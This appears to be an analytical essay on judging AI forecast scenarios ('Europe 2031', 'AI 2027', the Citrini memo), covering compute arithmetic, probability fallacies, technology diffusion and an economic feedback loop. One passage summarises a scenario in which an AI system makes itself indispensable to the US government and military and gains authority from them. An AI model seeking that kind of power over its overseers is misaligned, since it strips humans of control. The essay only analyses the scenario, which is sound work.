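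By then the authors had some evidence that Washington was willing to cut Europe off. Two days after *Europe 2031* appeared, the US government told Anthropic to stop foreigners using its latest model, Fable, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. The scenario had placed such a step in 2029. Negele said the order "somewhat vindicated" the prediction, though it came earlier and happened differently. He attributed it to security worries about the model and a quarrel between the government and the company. The order is good evidence that access is insecure, but weaker evidence for the compute policy, because his explanation did not involve a shortage of chips and more data centres in Europe might not have prevented it.

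Negele also said that China had begun restricting access to certain open models, which he counted as another success for the scenario. These restrictions are much narrower than a ban, but they make a ban easier to imagine.

Kaltheuner is most persuasive on the guarantee. In the story, Washington routinely decides to halve Europe's compute during a shortage, and she argues that no legal promise would prevent this. Negele answers that with enough compute on its soil, Europe would also have leverage, since it could in theory shut the data centres down. That threat would be strongest during a shortage, when losing capacity would hurt American companies most. But Europe would lose the use of the data centres too, and it would need a steady supply of new American chips to keep the threat credible. AI World, which tracks European data centre projects, expects most of the compute in use in 2026 to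 be outdated for training large models by 2031.

### Checking the compute figures

The authors want Europe to host 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031, up from about 5 per cent. Kaltheuner objects that this modest-sounding share would mean 55 gigawatts (GW). Europe has about 2 GW today. Running continuously, 55 GW would draw about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which she says is more than Germany consumed in 2024.

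Her conversion is right. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the authors put the world total at 373 GW in 2031, and 15 per cent of that is 56 GW. A year has 8,760 hours, so 55 GW running throughout would use

55 GW × 8,760 hours = 481,800 GWh ≈ 482 TWh.

Germany consumed a similar amount of electricity in 2024. Whether its total was above or below 480 TWh depends on what is included, such as network losses. Data centres do not run at full power all year, and at an average load of 80 per cent they would use about 385 TWh. The 2 GW figure agrees with the authors' estimate for the end of 2026.

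But comparing 55 GW with 2 GW exaggerates what the policy would add, because the authors expect Europe to have almost 21 GW by 2031 with no change of policy, provided that most of the announced projects go ahead. The proposal therefore adds about 35 GW, or 307 TWh a year at full power. That is still nearly as much as the 36 GW that S&P Global's *European data center power demand to double by 2030, straining grids* (2025) forecasts for all European data centres in 2030, including those unrelated to AI.

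The world total of 373 GW is much less certain than the conversion. The authors start from a forecast by the AI Futures Project and slow it down to allow for bottlenecks in chip production. They then check the result against the number of chips that ASML's most advanced machines could produce. They expect about 700 of these machines to exist by 2031. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI, the chips made between 2026 and 2031 could use 390–430 GW. The industry might therefore be able to supply enough chips for 373 GW, but the check does not test whether customers will pay for them.

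Two consultancies expect much less. *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026) gives a McKinsey forecast of about 220 GW for all data centres in 2030, with a range from 170 to 300. About 70 per cent of that would be for AI, or 154 GW in the central case, and 15 per cent of this AI capacity is only 23 GW. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) forecasts a total of nearly 350 GW by 2035, with nearly 60 per cent, or roughly 210 GW, for AI. Differences in the years covered and in how the forecasters count capacity can hardly explain the whole gap.

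If McKinsey's central figure is right, Europe's expected 21 GW would be about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. Europe would almost reach the target without adopting the policy, although developers would presumably cancel some projects if demand were that low. It needs to be clearer whether the target is a share of the world's compute or a number of gigawatts. The share probably matters more for bargaining with Washington, but the gigawatts determine how many power stations and grid connections Europe has to build.

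### Signposts, shaping and hedging for Europe 2031

A signpost works best with a threshold chosen in advance, because otherwise people can interpret almost any news as confirmation. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, set thresholds for its scenario set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by reducing 25 candidate assumptions to nine and writing each as a condition that is either met or not. One is that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Another is that anyone can download the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

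A government considering the compute policy could do the same. It might treat the frontier's lead as lasting if the best open model stays more than nine months behind the best closed one for a year. It could treat compute as scarce if the price of renting AI chips rises while supply is growing quickly. It could check for the open-model ban by watching for a Chinese law against publishing weights.

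The obvious shaping action is to agree the terms of access before giving American companies land and grid connections, since Europe will have less to offer afterwards. Kaltheuner would instead shape the market by having public bodies buy AI in ways that let them switch between models, so that losing any one of them would matter less. As a hedge, European developers could adapt open models that are already close to the frontier. A cheaper hedge would be to prepare the sites and grid connections first and order the chips in stages. The authors point out that some old industrial areas in Germany and Poland already have grid connections large enough for big data centres, and those connections would still be useful if demand for AI were lower than expected.

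### Multiplying the assumptions

Suppose a policy needs seven assumptions and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true. (All the probabilities from here on are illustrative, and none is an estimate for *Europe 2031*.) If the assumptions are independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the others, the chance that all seven hold is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, or 21 per cent.

A reader who finds each assumption convincing can easily miss how low this is. It is the conjunction fallacy again, on a larger scale.

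Assumptions about AI are rarely independent, however. Suppose that a single cause affects all seven. In half of possible futures the cause is present and each assumption has a 95 per cent chance of being true. In the other half it is absent and each has a 65 per cent chance. Each assumption still has an 80 per cent chance on average, but the chance of all seven is now

½ × 0.95⁷ + ½ × 0.65⁷ ≈ ½ × 0.698 + ½ × 0.049 ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent.

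A shared cause makes the whole chain more likely because the failures tend to occur in the same futures. Futures without that cause tend to have several failures each, but one failure is enough to break the chain, so the extra ones make little difference. More of the other futures therefore have no failures.

The most plausible shared cause of the assumptions in *Europe 2031* is AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If that happens, the best models are more likely to stay ahead, firms will want more compute, and Washington will have better reasons to keep the models and compute for itself. If it doesn't, all of these assumptions become less likely. A reader with only an hour for the scenario should probably use it to examine whether AI will speed up research that much.

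The assumption that hosting compute deters a cut-off may instead be less likely to hold when the shared cause is present, because the more valuable frontier AI becomes, the more Washington has to gain by breaking its word. If this assumption has a 65 per cent chance when the shared cause is present and a 95 per cent chance when it is absent, and the other six behave as before, it still averages 80 per cent, but the chance that all seven hold falls from 37 to 27 per cent.

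If each of seven assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold can be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how they are related. It is 80 per cent if they all hold or fail together, and zero if at least one always fails. The assumptions about open models in *Europe 2031* make each other slightly less likely. Open models have to be dangerous enough in 2027 to frighten two governments into a ban, but not good enough for European firms to manage with the copies they have already downloaded.

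The general rule is to estimate each assumption on the condition that the earlier ones have turned out true:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₇) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₇ given A₁ to A₆).

In the example with the shared cause, the last of these probabilities is 92 per cent instead of 80, because if six assumptions have already held, the cause is very probably present. Choosing assumptions that seem independent reduces the problem but does not remove it. The Centre for Future Generations tried this and still had to discard combinations it considered unrealistic, such as an escalating race between the United States and China without AI that can speed up research.

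### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event seem far too unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so arrived at about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this example in 2016 to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

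People who commit the multiple-stage fallacy often divide an event into more stages than it needs. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 98 or 99 per cent, so every extra stage lowers the product. They also tend to judge the later stages by how the world looks now, when they should assume the earlier stages have succeeded. A Trump who had survived months of scrutiny and won early primaries would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver saw in August. Finally, they leave out other ways of reaching the same result. One surprising outcome does not prove that Silver's estimate of 2 per cent was wrong, but the later stages would probably have been easier for a candidate who had passed the earlier ones.

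A hostile reader of *Europe 2031* could easily make the same mistake. The table lists "the best models stay well ahead" and "open models cannot fill the gap" in separate rows, but the case for the policy does not require both a large lead and a ban on open models. If closed models are far better than open ones, Europe needs access to them whether or not anyone bans the open ones. If a ban removes the open models, a smaller lead may be enough. Suppose a decisive lead and an effective ban are independent and each has a 60 per cent chance. The chance of both is 36 per cent, but the chance of at least one is 84 per cent, so multiplying the two probabilities would make this part of the argument look less than half as likely as it is.

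Anyone defending a long scenario can also abuse the idea by calling an unwelcome product a multiple-stage fallacy. One check is to estimate the probability of the outcome directly, before multiplying, and then look for the stage that explains the difference. If the direct estimate is 50 per cent and the product is 10 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, and the reader can usually find out which by merging stages that really rest on the same assumption.

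It also helps to estimate the probability of the opposite outcome. For Europe to keep cheap and secure access to good AI without a new policy, some combination of other things has to go right. Perhaps open models stay legal and keep up, or the US government never sees a reason to impose further restrictions. Sceptics of a scenario seldom list the assumptions behind their own view, and these may look no stronger than the scenario's. Kaltheuner does better than most, because she describes several futures and does not claim to know which will happen.

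### The story and its main outcome

The exact story of *Europe 2031* requires the ransomware wave in 2027, the rationing in 2029, the French debt crisis and the ultimatum over ASML to happen in order and roughly on time. The probability of that is close to zero, as it would be for any story this detailed, and *Europe 2031* says that the dates are not the point. Its main outcome is that by the early 2030s Europe relies on AI that others can withhold, and is poorer and weaker because of it. That could happen in many ways the story does not mention.

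The order to Anthropic is an example. In the story, foreigners lose access because compute runs short and Washington sorts countries into tiers. In June 2026, they lost access to one model because of a security scare and a political quarrel. A reader who had estimated the chance of a cut-off by multiplying the probabilities of the story's steps would have missed this route.

To estimate the main outcome, the reader has to add the other routes back in. Suppose that a story's chain has a 21 per cent chance and always produces the outcome. If the chain fails, there is still a 30 per cent chance of reaching the outcome some other way. The total is

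0.21 + 0.79 × 0.30 ≈ 0.45, or 45 per cent.

More than half of that comes from futures the authors did not describe, so refuting their chain would still leave a substantial risk.

Even a good estimate of the main outcome does not give the probability that the authors' policy would work. Europe could spend the money and still decline much as they fear, if Washington ignored Europe's bargaining chip. The data centres could also turn out to be a good investment even if nobody rations anything. Kaltheuner complains that the authors dramatise the consequences of inaction and leave out the consequences of acting on a false scenario. That complaint is fair even if the decline is likely.

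## Separating what AI can do from what society does with it

The first assumption listed for *Europe 2031* was "AI changes whole economies within a few years". This one assumption covers thousands of separate decisions by companies, regulators, workers and voters. Scenario authors often leave these decisions out. They draw up a capability timeline, which gives the dates when they expect AI systems to become able to do given tasks, and then assume that each new capability produces its own social effect. In such a scenario, an AI system might pass the bar exam in spring, and law firms might dismiss half their junior lawyers by winter.

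GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam in 2023. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the exam rewards recalling and applying the law, which language models do well. It is a poor test of preparing a legal filing, where reasonable lawyers can disagree about strategy. A firm that wanted to use GPT-4 would also have had to decide who would check its work and who would be liable for its mistakes.

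Farrell and Shalizi complain in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that writers on AGI treat it as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. In such a story, nobody in a ministry, court or company does anything that could change the outcome.

### From a capability to its effects

A fuller story would include most of the steps below. The examples, mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor, show how much the delays can vary.

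| Step | Who has to act | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system does the task in a test | AI developers | Often quick, and outsiders may not know at first |
| It does the task reliably | Developers, testers, early customers | Over two decades for self-driving cars |
| Someone builds a usable product | Software companies | Almost a year before ChatGPT chose "thinking" models for its users |
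| People adopt it | Workers, managers, households | Two years for 40 per cent of American adults to try generative AI |
| Firms reorganise work around it | Managers, unions, training colleges | Nearly four decades for electricity in factories |
| Jobs and prices change | Employers, customers, competitors | Little sign of it in Danish data up to early 2024 |
| Politicians and courts respond | Legislators, regulators, judges, voters | New curbs on trading after the 2010 Flash Crash, but air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology |
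| The response alters AI development | Investors, developers, regulators | Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind after losing its licence |

The order is only approximate. Politicians can respond before most people have used a system, as the US government did when it told Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable. Events at every stage also affect development, since customers' money pays for the next models and an accident can frighten both customers and investors. A scenario in which capability keeps rising through a deep slump therefore needs an explanation of who keeps paying for development.

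The later steps are also harder to predict than the earlier ones. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, give software as an example. Developers trained language models, companies turned them into code editors, and individuals began making simple apps with them. Society might eventually adapt through what he calls "extreme personalization". Few people could have predicted that from a coding benchmark, and it is unclear how many programmers such a world would employ.

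### What a date for AGI refers to

Sarma and colleagues reduce the sequence to three stages:

- **Capability** exists once any AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system.
- **Deployment** comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows.
- **Societal transformation** begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

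Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast how it will change society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

A reader can label each date in a scenario with its stage. The superhuman coder of March 2027 in *AI 2027* is a capability, while the unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent in the Citrini memo is a transformation. But some important events don't fit neatly into one stage. OpenBrain uses 200,000 copies of Agent-3 for its own research, so the capability is in heavy use even if no widely used product contains it.

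Sarma and colleagues also report a survey that appears to measure the gap between the stages. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labour would be fully automated. The median dates for a 50 per cent chance were 2047 and 2116, earlier than the 2060 and 2164 given in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

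That explanation is probably wrong. Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that beat humans at every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Much of the gap must come from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues, who directed language models to write most of their report's text, list it as a framing effect in a later chapter. The 69-year gap looks like the inconsistent answers that Tversky and Kahneman got in Istanbul, and it is not an estimate of how long AI takes to spread.

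The survey is also three years old. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. Metaculus's target is easier to meet than the survey's, so their dates are not directly comparable either.

### The argument for slow diffusion

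Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They present this as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were normal. Their main claim is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, households and governments, is likely to be slow, and they give several reasons for this.

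One reason for slow adoption is caution. An earlier paper listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch in advance. A tool for predicting sepsis, built by the medical software company Epic, seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help detect sepsis before the doctor suspects it.

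Reorganisation takes longer still. Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882, but electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy, and hire and train them differently. Industries had to find the right design by experiment, because no one could work it out from the motor alone.

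AI systems also have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast they can improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and many organisations won't share their data, so AI systems may need to repeat this process in each industry or even each firm.

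Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adapt as automation spreads. Once machines do a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. A large part of the economy is therefore unlikely to be automated all at once.

They believe all this would hold however fast AI capabilities improved. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by redesigning itself. In a footnote, however, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly making itself better at improving AI.

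The guide also calls the thesis "almost tautological" for those who share its view of how technology affects society. The existence of the steps does seem nearly self-evident, since hardly anyone would deny that social effects depend on what people do with AI. But whether the steps take decades is an empirical question, and the history of electricity is only one piece of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they consider such forecasting pointless. This avoids false precision but makes their view harder to score than *AI 2027*.

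### The replies

In the AI Futures Project's mid-2025 response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool holds long meetings, pays millions of dollars and trains its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask a chatbot without getting permission. Alexander, a doctor himself, says that he and many of his colleagues do this. A general-purpose system that resembles a human assistant needs much less integration than the specialised software of the 2010s.

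This point is strong for individual use but weaker for reorganisation, because a doctor with a chatbot still works in a hospital with the same number of beds and the same rules about who may prescribe.

Alexander also denies that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show any natural limit on how fast such technology can develop. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience could do without most of the data, although the teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. If AI does become that efficient, some of the delays in the table will shrink. Others will not; for example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are. Alexander thinks superintelligent AI could help cut red tape, but someone with legal authority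 would still have to agree to the cuts.

*AI 2027* depends on early adoption by only AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The AI Futures Project argues that AI companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI and already use their newest models. Narayanan and Kapoor say less about the government and the armed forces. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified systems and different pressures.

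*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with earlier technologies, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily continue to resemble theirs. That is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a year or two without major effects.

### What adoption figures can settle

Each side cites adoption figures, sometimes from the same survey. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used AI so little that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The effect on labour productivity is roughly

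share of working hours that use AI × extra output in those hours.

The figures imply about 25 per cent more output in each hour that people work with AI. At the top of the range, where AI is used in 3.5 per cent of working hours, the total gain in output is 3.5% × 25% ≈ 0.9 per cent. If AI improved until it doubled output in those hours, the gain would still be only 3.5 per cent. If AI's capability stayed the same but its use spread to 30 per cent of working hours, the gain would be 7.5 per cent. Capability and use are linked, because people use better tools more, but a scenario that gives only the capability doesn't contain enough information to calculate the gain.

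User numbers are a poor substitute for hours of use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which was widely cited as a sign of rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide responds that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Growth then picked up, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025. None of these figures shows what people were using ChatGPT for. AI as Normal Technology points out that fewer than 1 per cent of users turned to its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically. The main limit on use had been the product's design, and this update removed much of that limit.

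Surveys of the same profession can also suggest very different levels of AI use. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The surveys may have reached different kinds of doctors, and "clinical decisions" covers far more than diagnosis. A reader would need to see the questions before accepting either survey as evidence.

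Workers may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The programmers' misjudgement is more worrying, because many adoption surveys ask people how much time AI saves them.

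The economy as a whole still looked ordinary in spring 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in *AI as Normal Technology*, say he accepts their view of jobs because American growth is average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

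This counts against anyone who claims that mass displacement has already happened. It helps much less in deciding between the two views, since neither predicts that the largest effects would have arrived by now. Sarma and colleagues note that economists also expect a lag with technologies that later prove transformative, because firms first have to invest in reorganising. Averages can also hide effects on particular groups. If a firm stops recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, the people affected may be too few to move the national unemployment rate.

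On the other side, the AI Futures Project suggests judging AI's importance by what users are willing to pay, which has grown unusually fast. Payments are stronger evidence than survey answers. But companies often pay for a technology before they know whether it is profitable, and some of the biggest buyers of AI are AI companies.

Low growth forecasts are also poor evidence that a much more capable AI would spread slowly. O'Neill and colleagues compare studies whose forecasts range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. They trace most of the difference to disagreement over AGI, which AI researchers tend to expect and economists tend not to. The low forecasts consider only recent models, such as GPT-4.

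The most useful evidence would follow the same technology through several steps. A statistics office could regularly ask firms whether they use AI, then whether it has affected their profits. In software, researchers could compare how much code programmers write with how many programs companies release and customers download. If programmers wrote far more code but releases hardly increased, the delay would lie somewhere after the coding. For jobs, researchers should track the employment of people in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations, because a hiring freeze would show there first.

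### Effects that need few users

Slow diffusion is a good objection to forecasts of mass unemployment or explosive growth, which require a great many firms to change how they work, but a poor one to forecasts of events that need only a handful of users.

Cyberattacks are the clearest case. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society can build up its defences. Thompson accepts their view of jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and these positions are consistent. Slow diffusion may even make attacks worse, because a hospital that takes ten years to adopt new software will also be slow to adopt new defences.

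A laboratory can automate its research without any outside customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of AI development matters less because risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. But a company that hands its research over to AI systems has deployed them, and *AI 2027* is largely about what follows. A better objection to that part of the story is that research has bottlenecks. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which hardware, data or missing theoretical insights could hold up progress for a decade or more after AI can do all the research work. This is an argument about capability, so the number of law firms using chatbots is irrelevant to it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that outsiders might see little of rapid progress inside a laboratory, which is one reason they tie security measures to capabilities but let labour policy wait for effects in the job market.

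Political decisions and market movements can be just as fast. The committee in *AI 2027* has about ten voters, so it can decide quickly. Investors sold shares after reading the Citrini memo, long before AI agents could have caused the slump it describes.

### Redrawing the story

A reader can find out which parts of a scenario depend on adoption by retelling it in two ways. In the first, AI stops improving on the day the scenario was published, but people keep learning to use what exists. In the second, AI improves exactly as the scenario describes, but wide adoption takes fifteen years.

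If AI capabilities stopped improving, the Citrini memo would lose less of its story than one might expect. Companies would still spend years reorganising, and some would cut jobs. If the memo's claim is that this alone could cause a slump, its argument is mainly about economics, and disputes over the next model's abilities are a distraction. *AI 2027* would lose almost everything after its opening, because each later event needs a better AI system than the last. *Europe 2031* would keep its ransomware wave, since criminals could do a great deal with existing models. But other developers would soon catch up with the best American models, so access to those models would be worth much less.

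With adoption slow, it would be very hard for automation alone to raise unemployment to the memo's 10.2 per cent by June 2028. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, made a similar objection. Fear might still cause part of the rise if households saved more or employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over, but that would be a different story from the memo's.

Most of *AI 2027*, up to the committee's vote in October 2027, does not depend on fast adoption. OpenBrain can speed up its own research, and China can steal the weights, without any ordinary company changing how it works. The race ending depends more on adoption, because Agent-4's successor has to make itself indispensable to the American government and military, two of the largest bureaucracies in the world. The AI Futures Project has some evidence that they are moving quickly. In one survey, 51 per cent of government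 employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Defense Department also signed $800 million of contracts with AI companies in mid-2025, earlier than the scenario's date of late 2026. But an official who drafts letters with a chatbot has not given it any authority, and signing contracts does not make the department dependent on AI. *AI 2027* would need to show how authority passes to the AI, office by office, in so short a time.

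Slow adoption of AI would weaken the claim in *Europe 2031* that better-equipped foreign firms leave European ones behind, because the foreign firms would be slow too. It would also reduce demand for compute, although AI companies could still keep chips scarce by using them for research. The ransomware attacks could happen whether adoption is fast or slow, so a government that doubts everything else in the scenario would still have good reason to prepare for them.

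## Rebuilding the Citrini memo as an economic model

The Citrini memo's central claim is that layoffs caused by AI would lead to further layoffs. A few lines of algebra show what must be true for that to happen.

### The memo's story

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a note to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the scenario, American unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026.

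The trouble starts with software. By late 2025, AI coding agents are good enough that a company can build a rough copy of a program it used to rent, or at least threaten to. One buyer gets 30 per cent off a renewal this way. Software companies and their customers cut staff and spend the savings on AI. ServiceNow, which charges by the user, loses 15 per cent of its licences at clients that cut 15 per cent of their staff. In 2027, shopping agents compare every price and squeeze travel sites, insurers, card companies and DoorDash. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs (a product manager on $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000), and people still in work save more in case they lose their jobs too. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is in recession.

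Then the losses reach lenders. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Life insurers are heavily exposed to similar debts, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 per cent in a year, and investors are starting to doubt mortgages taken out by people with excellent credit records.

A single feedback loop drives the memo's scenario. AI improves, and companies lay off workers and spend the savings on more AI. Those workers then buy less, and companies that lose sales protect their margins by buying still more AI. Citrini twice says this loop has "no natural brake".

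The firm does not seem to have expected the slump. It ends the memo by saying that some of these events certainly won't happen, and in June 2026 it called itself "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and American shares (Citrini 2026, *Macro Memo*).

### The market fall of 23 February

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day the Dow fell 821 points, while shares in DoorDash fell 6.6 per cent, the investment firm KKR 9 per cent and IBM nearly 13 per cent. These figures come from Linas's newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which attributes the Dow's fall entirely to the memo.

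Others were more careful. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the week's dip as perhaps the first "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the memo may have played a role, but he lists plenty of other reasons investors had to be nervous. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had announced new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and people feared an American attack on Iran. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) also questions whether the sell-off was about AI.

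Fear of AI was moving markets before the memo appeared. Five days earlier, Frank Flight (2026) had called this fear the dominant story in markets in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, a note for Citadel Securities. The memo may have focused a sell-off that was already under way.

IBM's fall is the hardest to attribute to the memo, which describes the ruin of DoorDash's business and a slide in KKR's shares but never mentions IBM. Investors could have applied the memo's argument about ServiceNow to IBM, or sold IBM for an unrelated reason. A proper test would compare hourly share prices of the companies the memo names with those of similar companies it leaves out. Without that test, the evidence shows only that the memo may have contributed.

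### The loop as arithmetic

Suppose AI first removes 2 per cent of the country's labour income. The people who lost it spend less, so the businesses they bought from cut pay and jobs too. Let k be the further labour income lost for each dollar lost in the round before. The total loss, in per cent, is

2 + 2k + 2k² + 2k³ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

| k | Total loss from a first loss of 2 per cent |
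|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 4 per cent |
| 0.8 | 10 per cent |
| 0.9 | 20 per cent |
| 1 or more | No limit, until something outside the loop stops it |

"No natural brake" is therefore a claim that k is at least 1. Citrini gives no value for k, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn, and 56 per cent of the value of output goes to labour. If firms cut their payroll in line with their sales, each lost dollar of wages costs other workers 0.85 × 0.56, or about 48 cents. The loss is smaller in the first round, because the employer keeps the dollar it no longer pays. If its owners and suppliers spend 35 cents of that dollar, total spending falls by 50 cents and other workers lose 28 cents.

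Getting from 48 cents to a dollar requires firms to respond to lost sales by automating faster than they otherwise would. The memo's argument depends on this assumption. Citrini Research supports it with the example of ServiceNow, arguing that the companies most threatened by AI adopt it most aggressively because they have no viable alternative. That is plausible for software companies, but a restaurant chain with fewer customers may have little left to automate and no money to do it with.

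The memo's own example also undercuts the loop. Its example company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so only half of the saving goes into AI, not every dollar as Citrini writes. The other $15 million goes to shareholders, lenders, the government or customers, who will spend some of it.

In the Citrini memo, a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent, and white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of that spending. If the 2 per cent who lost their jobs were typical white-collar spenders and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 per cent. The rest has to come from layoffs among unusually big spenders, or from people who still have jobs but spend less for fear of losing them, and that fear could raise k without any further automation.

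Unemployment could reach 10.2 per cent without an endless loop. It was about 4.3 per cent when the memo appeared, so it would have to rise by 5.9 points. If job losses multiply in the same way as income losses, a first wave of 1.2 points is enough at k = 0.8, and 4.1 points at k = 0.3. Proving that k is below 1 therefore refutes "no natural brake", but ruling out 10.2 per cent also requires showing that the first wave will be small.

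Early data would not settle the value of k either. After two rounds, the total loss is 3.6 per cent at k = 0.8 and 4.2 per cent at k = 1.1, a difference well within the range of ordinary disputes over economic statistics. After ten rounds, the total loss is 8.9 per cent at k = 0.8 and 32 per cent at k = 1.1.

### Flight and Krugman

Citadel Securities published its reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), two days after the memo. The reply disputes both the first wave and k.

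His best argument about the first wave is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take orders of magnitude more compute than companies use now, which would push up its price. Once AI costs more than a person for a given task, firms stop replacing people at that task. In Citrini's memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. The agent's cost could rise 75-fold before it matched her monthly salary of $15,000. That margin may be too small, because "orders of magnitude" more compute means at least 100 times as much, and $200 looks more like the price of a subscription than the cost of running an agent all day.

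In April, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) added that long tasks are especially expensive because an agent has to keep reprocessing a growing record of its own work. Flight cites Uber's chief technology officer, who said by mid-April that his AI budget was already "blown away". Flight calculates that Uber was spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate. This is only one company, and the overspending also suggests that Uber wanted far more AI than it had planned for, even at current prices.

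Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Flight expects slow adoption. He notes that between May 2025 and the following April, job advertisements rose 18 per cent for software engineers and accountants and 9 per cent in customer service and in banking and finance, while advertisements overall fell 4 per cent. This is evidence against a wave of layoffs having begun by then. It is weaker evidence of what companies will do once the engineers they are hiring have finished installing the AI, an objection Flight raises himself. He reasonably answers it with the figures for the other occupations, although they cover less than a year.

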